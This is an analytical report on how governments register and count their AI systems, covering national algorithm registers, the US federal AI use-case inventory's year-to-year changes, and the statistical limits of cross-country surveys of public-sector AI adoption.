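Asking every government body directly is a better way to find out what a register misses. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this and found 433 systems, only 5% of which were in the Dutch register. That figure somewhat exaggerates the gap, because 167 of the systems were experiments and 141 had ended. The Dutch standard allows bodies to register a system before deployment but does not require it (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*). The Court's full report puts the number of systems in use at 120 (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*), so the register covered at most about a fifth of them.

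All 70 bodies replied to the audit, but it left out military and intelligence systems and civil servants' ad hoc use of programs such as ChatGPT (NL Times, 2024). The auditor found that the bodies had not assessed the risks of more than half of their systems. Bodies classify their own systems, and they have an incentive to call them low-risk because that spares them extra requirements. A register built on these classifications will have the same bias.

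The 5% figure is now out of date. More than 500 Dutch government organisations had published entries by April 2026, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The interior ministry wants 1,600 descriptions by the end of 2026, and it has asked the government's internal audit service to examine how consistently organisations fill them in. The audit is arguably more important than the target, since officials can reach the target by registering many harmless tools.

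### Who has to register, and who checks

China and Britain both require registration, but for different organisations and with different consequences. Before a Chinese company can launch a public AI service, it must submit a security self-assessment on a template for its type of algorithm. For a large language model, it must also submit data-labelling rules, lists of blocked keywords and test questions. Regulators can block a launch, order a service to be taken offline or impose fines, and some app stores require a registration number before they accept an app.

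Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 Chinese entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, and 67.3% of the entries were generative AI services. The regulator publishes only a few basic facts about each entry, such as its name, owner and main purpose, in batches of Word files. The regulator itself receives far more detail, although Pi and colleagues doubt that officials can check it properly.

In Britain, by contrast, public bodies write their own records, often long ones, and publish them in a searchable database. No outside authority verifies the records, and a body that fails to file faces no formal penalty. Registration became mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but the register held just seven records in March, according to a later Computer Weekly article. That month, the National Audit Office, which audits central government, reported that only eight of the 32 organisations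 that answered a question about the standard said they always or usually complied with it.

Ministers have sometimes seemed unsure how many records the register holds. In July 2025 one minister told parliament that the government had published over 70 (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). In November another said "over 36", in an answer also on Parallel Parliament. Both can technically be true. By mid-2026 the register had 133 entries.

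A record can also become outdated. In 2022 two English police forces registered DARAT, a tool for grading the risk of further domestic abuse. Their record listed 46 risk factors, and they promised an impact assessment before deployment. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the police had neither added the assessment nor updated the record. Readers had to learn from other sources that the police had put the tool on hold.

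The scope of Britain's registration rule explains its low count more simply than non-compliance does. The rule covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly, so most software for internal work is exempt. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* recommends but does not require registration for the wider public sector, including councils.

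*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that government employees are the intended users of 86.3% of the 409 systems in Canada's federal register. That leaves about 56 for the public or mixed audiences. Under the British rule, Canada would list those 56 and the staff tools that influence decisions about people, such as software for screening travellers, but it would probably still drop most of its entries. The difference between Canada's 409 entries and Britain's 133 is therefore very weak evidence of which government uses more AI.

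Only 42 of Canada's more than 200 federal departments and agencies appear in its register, and a reader cannot tell whether the others use no AI or have not reported it. The register also does not name Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses in processing visa and permit applications. Critics have raised concerns about Chinook for years. Das and colleagues could not establish whether the department left it out or listed it under another name. It is also possible that officials do not regard it as AI.

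Germany has no federal register like the Dutch or British ones. The closest thing is MaKI, a platform where federal bodies voluntarily describe their AI applications, mainly so that other bodies can reuse them. In May 2026 it listed 115 active systems and another 205 that bodies were planning, developing or retiring. Peljto and colleagues turned a 2025 proposal for a German national register into a checklist and applied it to MaKI. They found that the platform's fields for data-protection assessments were empty, without explanation, for every system they examined.

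The audit also covered Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German site with 1,305 AI projects. The site promotes research and innovation, mostly outside government, so its total isn't comparable to the Dutch register's 1,507, though the numbers are similar. Anyone looking for a German counterpart to the Dutch register could easily use the site by mistake.

Registers of any kind remain uncommon. In the OECD survey, 21 of 36 countries (58%) acknowledged the importance of algorithmic transparency, but only 11 (31%) had a standard or law requiring it and six (17%) had an open register. Three countries, Australia, Canada and Estonia, required agencies to report to a central repository of use cases, which need not be public. Another ten had repositories to which contributions were voluntary. The survey excludes the United States, which has the largest inventory.

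The list of countries with registers depends on who compiles it. The OECD lists six, which are Canada, Estonia, France, Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Das and Guha's national sources leave out Estonia and Korea but include Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Norway, all of which took part in the OECD survey. Timing does not fully explain the mismatch, because the OECD data cover 2023 and 2024, before Canada's federal register existed. The OECD must therefore have counted some earlier Canadian disclosure.

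### Whether registers help anyone hold a government to account

The Dutch government argues that people cannot challenge an algorithm they don't know about. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, told Digital Government that the register also gives regulators a starting point for checking whether officials work carefully. The DARAT case gives this some support. Pi and colleagues cite Amnesty International UK, which used British records when investigating police algorithms and reported that the police had put DARAT on hold. Amnesty could use the DARAT record to work out where to look, even though the record was unverified and outdated.

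Entries with little detail can also be useful when taken together. Thousands of Chinese chatbot filings show how quickly generative AI spread and which companies dominate, though nobody could audit a chatbot from its filing alone. Canada's register shows that Microsoft supplies 46 of the 409 federal systems. A member of parliament worried about dependence on foreign companies could use that figure without knowing how any of the systems work.

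Critics reply that governments can choose to disclose only harmless systems. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen found that the early registers of Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing. Peljto and colleagues report that Cath and Jansen call the result "ethics theater". Citizens may be reassured by a list that omits the systems most likely to harm them.

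Another complaint is that entries for sensitive systems leave out what a person would need to contest a decision. Canada's border agency has a name-search tool that flags travellers it rates as high-risk. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review a flag. A traveller can learn that the tool exists but not whether an officer has to act on its output, a situation Das and colleagues call "visibility without contestability".

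Caseworkers in the Dutch municipality that de Troya and colleagues studied use Avola, a rule-based program, to help decide who qualifies for welfare. According to the register, caseworkers make the final decision, and the municipality has carried out both a data-protection assessment and a fundamental-rights assessment. The entry records each assessment with a "yes" and includes no findings.

The researchers persuaded the municipality to show them the fundamental-rights assessment. They found no evidence of rights violations in it, but where the form asked how the municipality measured errors, staff had written that errors were too marginal to quantify. It is unclear how they knew this without measuring them.

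They then held mapping workshops with municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society groups. Participants received a large diagram of the system, drawn mainly from the register, marked what was missing and wrote down their questions. One participant asked whether caseworkers had the time and freedom to reject Avola's advice, especially if they had to justify doing so each time. From the maps, the researchers worked out how failures could combine. For example, an out-of-date address record could lead Avola to give wrong advice, and a caseworker could trust it. If the municipality then treated the resulting complaint as a one-off, nobody would correct the underlying fault.

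The study identified these possible failures with the help of only eight participants, and it does not show that any of them happened. It does show that a serious safety review takes much more work than reading a register entry. Even to identify possible failures, the researchers needed internal documents and cooperative officials, which a welfare applicant would not have. One ombudsman employee said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

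In *Algorithm Registers*, a study of Dutch registers, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) reports that watchdogs and oversight bodies did not find the registers useful, but that filling in the entries seemed to discipline the organisations themselves. Officials had to ask why they used an algorithm, what law allowed it and who was managing the risks. She therefore calls registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". The Dutch competition authority similarly says on Digital Government that the national register prompted it to update and expand its internal list.

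Helping organisations find out which AI systems they use seems to be the best-supported benefit of registers so far, although much of the evidence is self-reported. A municipality that discovers a forgotten fraud model while preparing its entries benefits even if no citizen reads them. None of these studies measured whether this leads to fewer wrongful decisions.

### A small common core

Das and Guha propose a short core of shared fields rather than one template for every country. These fields would include items such as a system ID, the responsible organisation, the stage and the date of the last update. Registers could then add modules on subjects such as risk, human involvement, evaluation and appeals, and publish the definitions they use.

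The core fields would take little work to add, since nearly all registers already record the organisation and the stage. The date would help readers spot entries like DARAT's. If international catalogues copied the national IDs, researchers could match records without comparing hundreds of titles by hand, and the overlap figures would be much more reliable. Governments would still need to agree on what "pilot" means, or entries in the shared stage field would look comparable when they aren't.

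The core would be considerably more useful if it also included the type of technology and the approximate number of people whose cases a system handles each year. The type of technology lets a reader separate AI from fixed-rule software, and 15 of the 16 sources already record it. The number of people does not seem to be among the 23 fields that Das and Guha compared, and agencies would find it harder to supply.

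Modules on risk and appeals will achieve little if bodies can leave them blank, as the German and American examples show. Peljto and colleagues relay a sensible recommendation, from a survey of 34 registers in the EU, that bodies should have to explain why they left any information out. A body might have a good reason, such as protecting a criminal investigation, and readers would at least know that the omission was deliberate.

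Adding fields to a register cannot reveal systems that are never entered in it. Shared definitions would not solve this and could make it worse. The German proposal follows the definition of AI in EU law, and the European Commission's guidelines on that definition give linear and logistic regression as examples of software that is not AI. A register that followed these guidelines could omit a regression model that selects families for fraud checks. The EU's own database of high-risk systems will also keep police and migration entries in a non-public section.

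Governments could solve part of the problem by requiring every public body to reply, including those with nothing to report. In Canada, readers could then distinguish a department that has no AI from one that never answered. If an auditor also checked a sample of the bodies that reported none, readers would know much more about what is missing than they could learn from any calculation based on two partial lists.

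## How the United States inventory changes from year to year

The United States already requires any federal agency that uses no AI to report this to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that compiles the inventory, and to post a notice on its website. OMB has also published lists for three years in a row, so researchers can test whether even one country's figures are comparable over time.

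The lists contain 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. The number of entries tripled in one year and grew by more than two-thirds in the next, but the 2023 figure is a doubtful starting point for measuring growth in federal AI use. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives about 1,200 current and planned uses for fiscal year 2022. According to Federal News Network, agencies had made 888 of those uses public, still more than the 710 on the 2023 list. NASA alone can explain the gap, since GAO counted 375 public uses there and FedScoop, a news site about federal technology, found only 33 on the consolidated list.

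### Two growth rates for the same year

GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reported that the inventory grew 105% in the latest year, from 1,757 entries in 2024. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gave the same growth figure. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reported 69% growth, starting from 2,133 entries.

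OMB published both baselines. Agencies had to submit their 2024 lists by 16 December, and the next day OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) showed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. OMB kept adding late submissions, and by 23 January its *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) showed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. The four added agencies were the Justice Department with 240 uses, Transportation with 66, Education with 54 and the credit union regulator with 16. Their combined 376 uses equal the increase in the total.

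The 105% figure therefore counts everything on the Justice Department's list as growth. Its baseline also leaves out many of the riskier systems. Between the two dates, the number of uses that agencies had labelled as affecting people's rights or safety rose from 227 to 351, and all 124 additions came from Justice.

The early count also distorts the previous year's growth figure. In mid-January 2025, the federal chief information officer wrote in *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025) that agencies had more than doubled their AI use since 2023. This matched the December count, which was 147% above the 2023 total. Eight days later, the updated count was 200% above it. Growth therefore slows from 147% to 105% the following year with the early count, but from 200% to 69% with the later one.

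### Research projects and office software

The later baseline is clearly better, but the 69% increase still doesn't measure how much more AI the government uses. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, accounting for more than a quarter of the whole increase. A NASA spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research and development projects it had previously left out.

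The Energy Department's entries rose from 79 to 340. It is less clear why, although the department had attributed an earlier jump, in 2023, to clearer rules on which research projects to report. The growth rate depends heavily on these two agencies:

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105.5% |
| Later 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69.3% |
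| Later count, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 50.6% |
| Later count, without NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 39.8% |

The last row does not show the true growth rate, because Energy may well have started many new projects. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, was asked whether the overall rise came from better reporting or new uses. She told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA."

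The reporting rules for ordinary office software lower the total. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists 20 common tasks, such as drafting documents, writing code and summarising long reports. If an agency uses commercial AI for one of them, it can report this once on a separate form, unless the use is high-impact. These reports do not count towards the total of 3,611.

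More than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, an OMB official said in a speech reported by FedScoop. Such a chatbot may add nothing to the inventory's total, while a small research project at NASA adds one entry. Agencies also differ in how they fill out the form. GovExec found 102 entries on the main list involving a version of Microsoft's Copilot. The Justice Department combines some tools into one entry if several of its components use the same product for the same purpose, according to the notes published with its inventory.

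The list also leaves out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems at other agencies. Those exclusions are much the same in both years, so they distort comparisons with other countries more than comparisons over time.

### Following the same system

A better way to measure change is to follow individual systems from one list to the next, as Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) did for all three releases in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*. A palimpsest is a manuscript scraped clean and written over, with traces of the earlier text remaining.

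The 2024 file has no column for identification numbers, so the researchers had to match names. Within each agency, they first linked entries whose titles were the same or began with the same long phrase. That produced 1,162 pairs between 2024 and 2025. For the remaining entries, a program compared titles, descriptions and bureaus and gave each possible pair a score:

score = 0.72 × title similarity + 0.20 × description similarity + 0.08 × bureau similarity

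The program then chose the best set of one-to-one pairs. The first author read 186 that scored at least 0.48 and passed a further test on wording, and accepted 170, bringing the total to 1,332. The manual check mattered because good and bad matches had similar scores. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" scored 0.51 and were a match, while "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.48 and were not.

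The 1,332 matches cover 62% of the 2024 entries but only 37% of the 2025 entries. The other 2,279 entries in 2025 could be new systems, old systems with new names, or old systems that an agency had never reported.

Among the matched uses, the number in full operation barely changed, from 584 to 579. Agencies brought 126 into operation from development or pilots, but they retired 80 operating ones and moved others back to an earlier stage or left their stage unclear. Almost a quarter of the projects in development in 2024 had ended by 2025. The growth in the inventory therefore came from entries that the researchers could not trace to the year before. Some of those entries would be new systems, so federal use may still have grown.

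The questions also changed. The public file had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The 2025 version dropped questions about computing resources, documentation and whether a system could act without direct human involvement, and added one about training for staff who operate high-impact systems. Das and colleagues compared answers only where both years' rules required an answer, to avoid mistaking a change in the rules for a change in openness.

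### Leaving the high-impact category

In 2024, agencies had to say whether each use was rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. The Trump administration replaced the first three labels with one, "high-impact". Agencies must take precautions with high-impact uses, such as testing the system and assessing its effects. The administration also created a label for uses that are "presumed" high-impact but that the agency has decided are not.

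Das and colleagues matched 272 uses that had been in the rights or safety categories in 2024. In 2025, agencies labelled 228 of them high-impact, put 16 in the "presumed" group and labelled the other 28 not high-impact, so 44, or about one in six, left the top category. Brookings matched entries separately, by agency and name, and got a similar result, with 175 uses keeping the top label and 32 losing it. Movement in the other direction was rarer, and only 13 of the 1,045 matched uses in neither category in 2024 became high-impact.

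Agencies also have fewer questions to answer about a use that leaves the category. In 2025, they had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring, training and appeals only for deployed high-impact uses. An agency had to justify putting a use in the "presumed" group, but it could label the same use "not high-impact" without explanation. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses that they moved to "not high-impact".

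Even the required justifications often contain little information. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its "presumed" entries, stating that the system's output does not serve as a "principal basis" for a significant decision. One of these entries was LexisNexis Accurint, which the department called rights-impacting in the first year and not high-impact in the second, although it described the system's outputs in the same words both years.

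Some of the 44 may never have belonged in the top category, and an agency that was cautious in 2024 could reasonably have corrected itself a year later. It is also unclear how much the test changed. Brookings contrasts the older wording, "control or significantly influence", with the newer "principal basis", but Das and colleagues find "principal basis" in both years' policies. Either way, "principal basis" is hard to apply when software advises an official who makes the final decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

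Two parts of the same department can classify the same tool differently. In 2025, the Office of Justice Programs classified PATTERN, which scores prisoners on their risk of reoffending, as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

The number of high-impact uses is therefore a poor guide to risk. It rose from 351 to 445 between the two years, while their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. NASA's research projects, almost none of them high-impact, account for more than a third of that fall. Without NASA, the 2025 share is about 14%. What counts as high-impact may also change again. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The next inventory could therefore show fewer high-impact uses even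 if agencies screen applicants with the same software.

### How two departments changed the averages

Das and colleagues also checked whether agencies disclosed more or less about the same systems over time. Most of the change came from the Justice Department, which filled in fields it had previously left blank, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which left more fields blank than before.

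| Question | Uses required to answer in both years | Answers gained | Of which Justice | Answers lost | Of which VA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| What data does the system use? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Does it have a security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

Between Justice and VA, one department started answering the question about personal information and the other stopped. Total gains and losses almost cancel out, so the overall response rate changed little. Without those two departments, there were just 2 gains and 14 losses.

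In 2024, VA listed the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including diagnoses, laboratory results and social history, and named race or ethnicity among the characteristics the model used. In 2025 it left those fields blank, although nothing in the inventory suggests that the system had changed.

Many of the blanks may have been temporary. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make high-impact systems comply with the rules or stop using them, and OMB published its consolidated list in mid-April. Das and colleagues report that VA later answered the risk questions for most systems and moved the rest to categories that did not require answers. Brookings' finding that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information is based on the April files, so it may overstate what is missing now.

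Later updates can also remove information. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes how the Department of Homeland Security revised its list in July 2026. The border agency took an identity-checking app for travellers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason and deleted its answers about safeguards. The immigration enforcement agency reclassified a licence-plate reader as a pilot and deleted its safeguard answers too. The department also disclosed in the update that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been operating since June 2025, although the January list had it in development. A researcher's count of the systems in use on a given date can therefore depend on when she downloads the list.

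### What auditors found

Auditors, unlike outside researchers, can compare the public list with an agency's internal records. In its 2023 review, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined, and two agencies had listed things they later decided were not AI. OMB has since rewritten the form twice, so those results are weak evidence about the quality of the current list.

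GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a more recent audit, examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In June 2025, the IRS's internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses, 65 of which were excluded from public reporting because the IRS considered them sensitive or they were exempt research. The public list for December 2024 had 49 uses, while the internal one had 107. The rules allowed most of these omissions, but GAO also found that tools for building criminal cases were missing even from the internal inventory.

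The IRS had start dates for its systems, so GAO could separate some of the real growth from late reporting. The agency reported 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 less than three years later, but 43 other uses had already begun by August 2022 and were added to the internal inventory only in 2023 or later. Including them, the IRS went from at least 53 uses to 126, or about 2.4 times as many, rather than twelve times as many. That is still fast growth, and GAO found that the IRS had started 84 of the 126 since June 2022. Rule changes also affected the count, because agencies had to list every regression model in 2023 but not in 2024.

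An agency's statement that it has no AI uses also needs checking. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports small firms with loans and advice, told GAO in the early review that it had none, but according to FedScoop it had used a machine-learning tool to look for fraud in pandemic loans since 2021. Hansen (2026) reports for the trade outlet MeriTalk that the SBA published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, partly because officials believed they had nothing to report, and that it kept its 2024 list internal. It published its first inventory in March 2026, with seven uses. Officials blamed poor records and staff turnover but could not fully explain the missing years, according to GAO's separate report on small-business programmes, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

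That first list was incomplete too. In September 2026 the SBA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that the list omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot, which could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent, was not high-impact, but the inspector general disagreed. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency has agreed to set up a process for collecting all its AI uses and identifying the high-impact ones.

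### What the inventory does better than most

Outsiders know about many of these faults because the American system is unusually open to checking. Congress requires the inventory by law, and agencies must include systems at every stage from development to retirement. They may withhold an entry only on legal or policy grounds, and under OMB's guidance, avoiding embarrassment is not a valid reason. Auditors such as GAO can see what agencies withhold and can publish the totals.

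OMB also leaves earlier releases online as spreadsheets. Without the 2024 file, nobody could have shown that 44 systems had left the top category or that VA's answers had disappeared. The two German platforms that Peljto and colleagues studied do not keep earlier versions of their entries, so the same analysis would be impossible there unless somebody had saved copies.

The inventories would be much easier to compare from year to year if every system kept one permanent public number. OMB's guidance already forbids agencies to reuse a retired system's number, but it lets them delete the column of numbers from the lists they publish. In the consolidated 2025 file, 704 entries have no number. Das and colleagues recommend permanent public identifiers and a stated reason whenever an agency moves a system into or out of the high-impact category. Providing the identifiers should take very little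 work, since agencies only have to stop removing them.

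## Surveys, scores and rankings of countries

Surveys don't depend on agencies keeping a register up to date, but two surveys can give opposite impressions of the same government. The OECD describes Estonia, France, Korea and the United Kingdom as "consistently high performers" on the maturity of AI in government, and France had every item the OECD scored. Yet France came last of the ten countries in Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026). About 45% of the French public servants in that survey never use AI at work, according to the Euronews article *Which countries are the worst and best in the public sector AI race?* (Min, 2026). The article described France, Germany and Britain as struggling, but Public First put Britain in a middle group with the United States.

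| Measure | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---:|---:|
| OECD: areas of central government that use AI, out of four | 4 | 3 |
| Iida and colleagues: overall rank among 195 countries | 2nd | 3rd |
| Iida and colleagues: score for public-sector adoption, out of 100 | 97.18 | 68.93 |
| Public First: group | Cautious (lowest) | Uneven (middle) |

The OECD and Public First can both be right, because they put different questions to different groups. The OECD asked governments whether they had particular institutions and whether central government used AI anywhere. Public First asked individual workers, most of them outside national government, about their experience of AI. A state can have a strategy, an ethics committee and a working AI system in every area even if nearly half its staff have never used a chatbot.

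The OECD's data also stop earlier, at the end of 2024, while Public First interviewed people in November and December 2025. It found that 74% of them used AI and that most of those users had started in the past year, after the OECD's data end.

### What governments report about themselves

The OECD's figures come from a 94-question survey on digital government, only part of which covers AI. Senior digital officials from 36 member countries and six candidates for membership completed it in the first half of 2025. According to the OECD's *Digital Government Index and Open, Useful and Re-usable Data Index* (2026), its staff then checked whether the supporting evidence matched each question, asked for more where it didn't, and amended some answers. Each government approved its final answers before the OECD calculated any scores.

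Examining evidence, as the OECD does, is much better than taking governments at their word, since a ministry would struggle to claim a strategy that doesn't exist. But the checks catch false claims better than omissions. If an official doesn't know about a system in another ministry, the OECD has no evidence to examine.

The maturity score also depends heavily on documents and committees. It covers AI strategies, how openly governments drew them up, oversight bodies, ethical advice and algorithmic transparency, as well as how governments use AI. Israel was the only member to report no AI use in any of the four areas, yet the OECD lists it among the countries that made significant progress on maturity.

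Israel's answer is also hard to believe. EUROSAI lists nine AI applications in Israeli government, including one that classifies imports for customs and one that helps the justice ministry assess risks from non-governmental organisations. The auditors worked until December 2025, so some of these systems may have started after the period the OECD covered, but it would be surprising if all nine had.

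The OECD's figures on AI use count the countries that answered yes for each area. Three countries joined the survey between the two rounds, so the fourth column below leaves them out to make the comparison fairer.

| Area of government | First round, 33 countries | Second round, 36 countries | Second round, same 33 | Changed from yes to no |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Internal processes | 23 (70%) | 31 (86%) | 28 (85%) | 2 |
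| Public services | 22 (67%) | 27 (75%) | 25 (76%) | 3 |
| Policymaking | 11 (33%) | 13 (36%) | 12 (36%) | 3 |
| Oversight and accountability | not asked | 12 (33%) | not available | not available |

The growth in internal processes and public services does not come from the new countries, but eight answers changed from yes to no. Mexico, Slovenia and Sweden reported AI in public services in the first round and none in the second. Governments can end projects, but Sweden's answer is odd because its employment service uses an algorithm to guide support for jobseekers. A new official may have understood the question differently.

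The OECD labels the two rounds 2023 and 2025, but the data are older than these labels suggest. The first round covers January 2021 to October 2022, according to the OECD's notes on the British results, so it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The second covers January 2023 to December 2024, so its figures are about two years old at the end of 2026.

A yes-or-no question also becomes less useful as the technology spreads. With 35 of 36 members using AI in at least one area, the headline figure can rise by only one, even if use within those countries grows tenfold. The seven members that use AI in all four areas aren't necessarily the heaviest users. A country with one small project in each area would be in this group, even if it used far less AI than a country with hundreds of systems in two areas.

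Governments also can't report AI use they don't know about. Only 20 of the 36 members said they used generative AI to support public servants. Public First, by contrast, found a lot of unofficial use. Among enthusiastic AI users whose employers provided few tools, 70% used AI for work without telling their manager.

### What public servants report

Public First recruited its respondents through online panels, whose members sign up to take surveys for a small payment. It removed people who answered suspiciously fast or slowly, failed attention checks or wrote text that looked automated. It then converted each remaining answer to a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for conditions that favour AI, and averaged the answers within five dimensions:

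- **Enthusiasm**: whether people feel positive about AI at work.
- **Education**: whether they have training and feel able to use it.
- **Enablement**: whether they have approved tools and technical support.
- **Empowerment**: whether they feel they have permission and clear rules.
- **Embedding**: whether AI is part of their normal systems and processes.

A person's score is the plain average of the five component scores, multiplied by 100, and a country's score is the average of its respondents' scores. Enthusiasm for AI therefore counts as much as having it. India is in the top group with a score of 71 for enthusiasm, although Public First says its systems and integration lag behind. The methodology sometimes uses the more accurate name "Public Sector AI Experience Index".

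One of the main findings is partly circular. Public First reports that 91% of public servants feel confident using AI in workplaces with high empowerment, compared with 45% where empowerment is low. But its definition of empowerment already includes feeling confident about using AI, so people who score high on it will naturally say they are confident. ITIF's press release and the index's summary also apply the 91% figure to "countries with clear guidance". That is a different claim, because a country with vague national rules can contain many workplaces with clear ones.

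#### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample of 300 people would differ from the whole workforce by chance. For a percentage, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. With p at 0.5 and n at 300, the margin is 5.7 percentage points. The margin for a difference between two countries with samples of this size is about 8 points, because chance affects both samples. If 50% of respondents in one country and 56% in another had used AI, the 6-point gap would be too small to show which workforce used it more.

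France's result is probably not due to chance. If 74% of all respondents use AI, about 26% don't, compared with 45% in France, a difference of 19 points. The order of countries with similar results is much less certain. Ten countries make 45 pairs, so even if AI use were identical in all ten, about two pairs of results would be expected to differ by more than the margin.

Average scores usually have smaller margins of error than percentages. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is typical, the margin would be about 2.3 points for a country's average and about 3.2 points for the difference between two countries. Public First's methodology gives no standard deviations or margins of error, so readers can't tell which differences in rank could be due to sampling error.

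The margins of error are wider in any fair comparison with the OECD, which asked only about central government. Only 36% of the sample worked in national government, or about 108 people per country if the share was the same everywhere. The margin of error for a group that size is more than 9 percentage points.

#### People who join panels

These margins are calculated as if every public servant had the same chance of being surveyed. That is almost certainly false for an opt-in panel, since people who fill in online surveys for money are probably more comfortable with technology than those who don't. Nobody knows how large the resulting bias is, or whether it is the same in each country.

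Suppose exactly 40% of public servants use AI in each of two countries. In the first, AI users are twice as likely as their colleagues to join a survey panel, and in the second they are equally likely. The survey would show about 57% use in the first country (0.8 / 1.4) and 40% in the second. Interviewing 30,000 people instead of 300 would make both figures more precise but leave the false gap of 17 points.

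Statisticians can correct some of this by weighting the sample to match the real workforce by age, job and level of government, but Public First's methodology describes no such weighting. Senior leaders make up 11% of its sample and frontline workers only 13%, which seems unrepresentative of a public sector with so many nurses, teachers and police officers. Frontline workers may have fewer uses for a chatbot, so a country with more of them in its sample would tend to score lower.

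Other surveys of officials have the same problem. Apolitical (2026), a learning platform for public servants, published results from 5,000 people in 26 countries who had completed its AI Readiness Check. It offers the check through its Government AI Campus, so the sample presumably contains many people who were already looking for AI training. The sample is larger than Public First's but not necessarily more representative.

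Publicity can distort the results further. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia ranks first globally in public sector AI adoption*, a press release about Public First's index, reports that 74% of public servants adopted AI in the past year, but that figure is the share who use it at all.

### When the same answer means different things

Even in a random sample, a French official and an Indian one might not mean the same thing by "confident". Countries differ in how likely people are to choose the ends of a scale rather than the middle, and in how readily they agree with whatever statement they are shown.

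Researchers check for this by testing measurement invariance, which means that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group. The test treats each answer as the result of a simple equation:

answer = starting point + slope × actual confidence + random error

The slope is how much answers to a question rise with real confidence, and the starting point is how high people tend to answer regardless of it. Researchers can compare average scores between countries only if both are the same in each country. Suppose workers in two countries have the same real confidence, worth 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, but the starting point is half a point higher in one country. The averages will be 3 and 3.5, or 50 and 62.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is a large gap for two equally confident workforces.

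The researcher first fits the equations with separate slopes and starting points for each country, then refits them with both forced to be equal across countries. If the second version fits the answers much worse, the questions work differently across countries. She may then be able to drop the questions that differ most and compare countries on the rest. If only the slopes match, she can still study how confidence relates to factors such as training within each country, but she shouldn't rank the countries.

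Public First's methodology doesn't describe a test of this kind, though its sample is probably large enough for one. The survey has some protection against people who agree with everything, because agreeing that there are barriers to using AI lowers a respondent's score. Its factual questions are also more reliable than its questions about feelings. Answers about whether someone has ever used AI at work depend less on temperament, although people may disagree about whether a translation tool counts. The 45% figure is therefore better evidence about France than the country's place in the index.

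The invariance test has a blind spot. If people in one country answer every question half a point too high, the data look exactly as they would if those people really were more confident. Anchoring vignettes can help here. These are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. For example:

*Maria uses her office's approved chatbot twice a week to summarise letters. She checks the summaries but doesn't know whom to ask when one is wrong. How confident is Maria in using AI?*

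If French respondents on average give both themselves and Maria a 2, and Indian respondents give both a 4, the two groups are about equally confident by this measure, but the Indian respondents use higher numbers. With a second vignette about someone more confident than Maria, researchers can place each respondent below, between or above the two.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues introduced this method in 2004 with an example from China and Mexico. Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had ruled for decades. When the researchers compared people's self-ratings with their ratings of the vignettes, Mexican respondents ranked higher.

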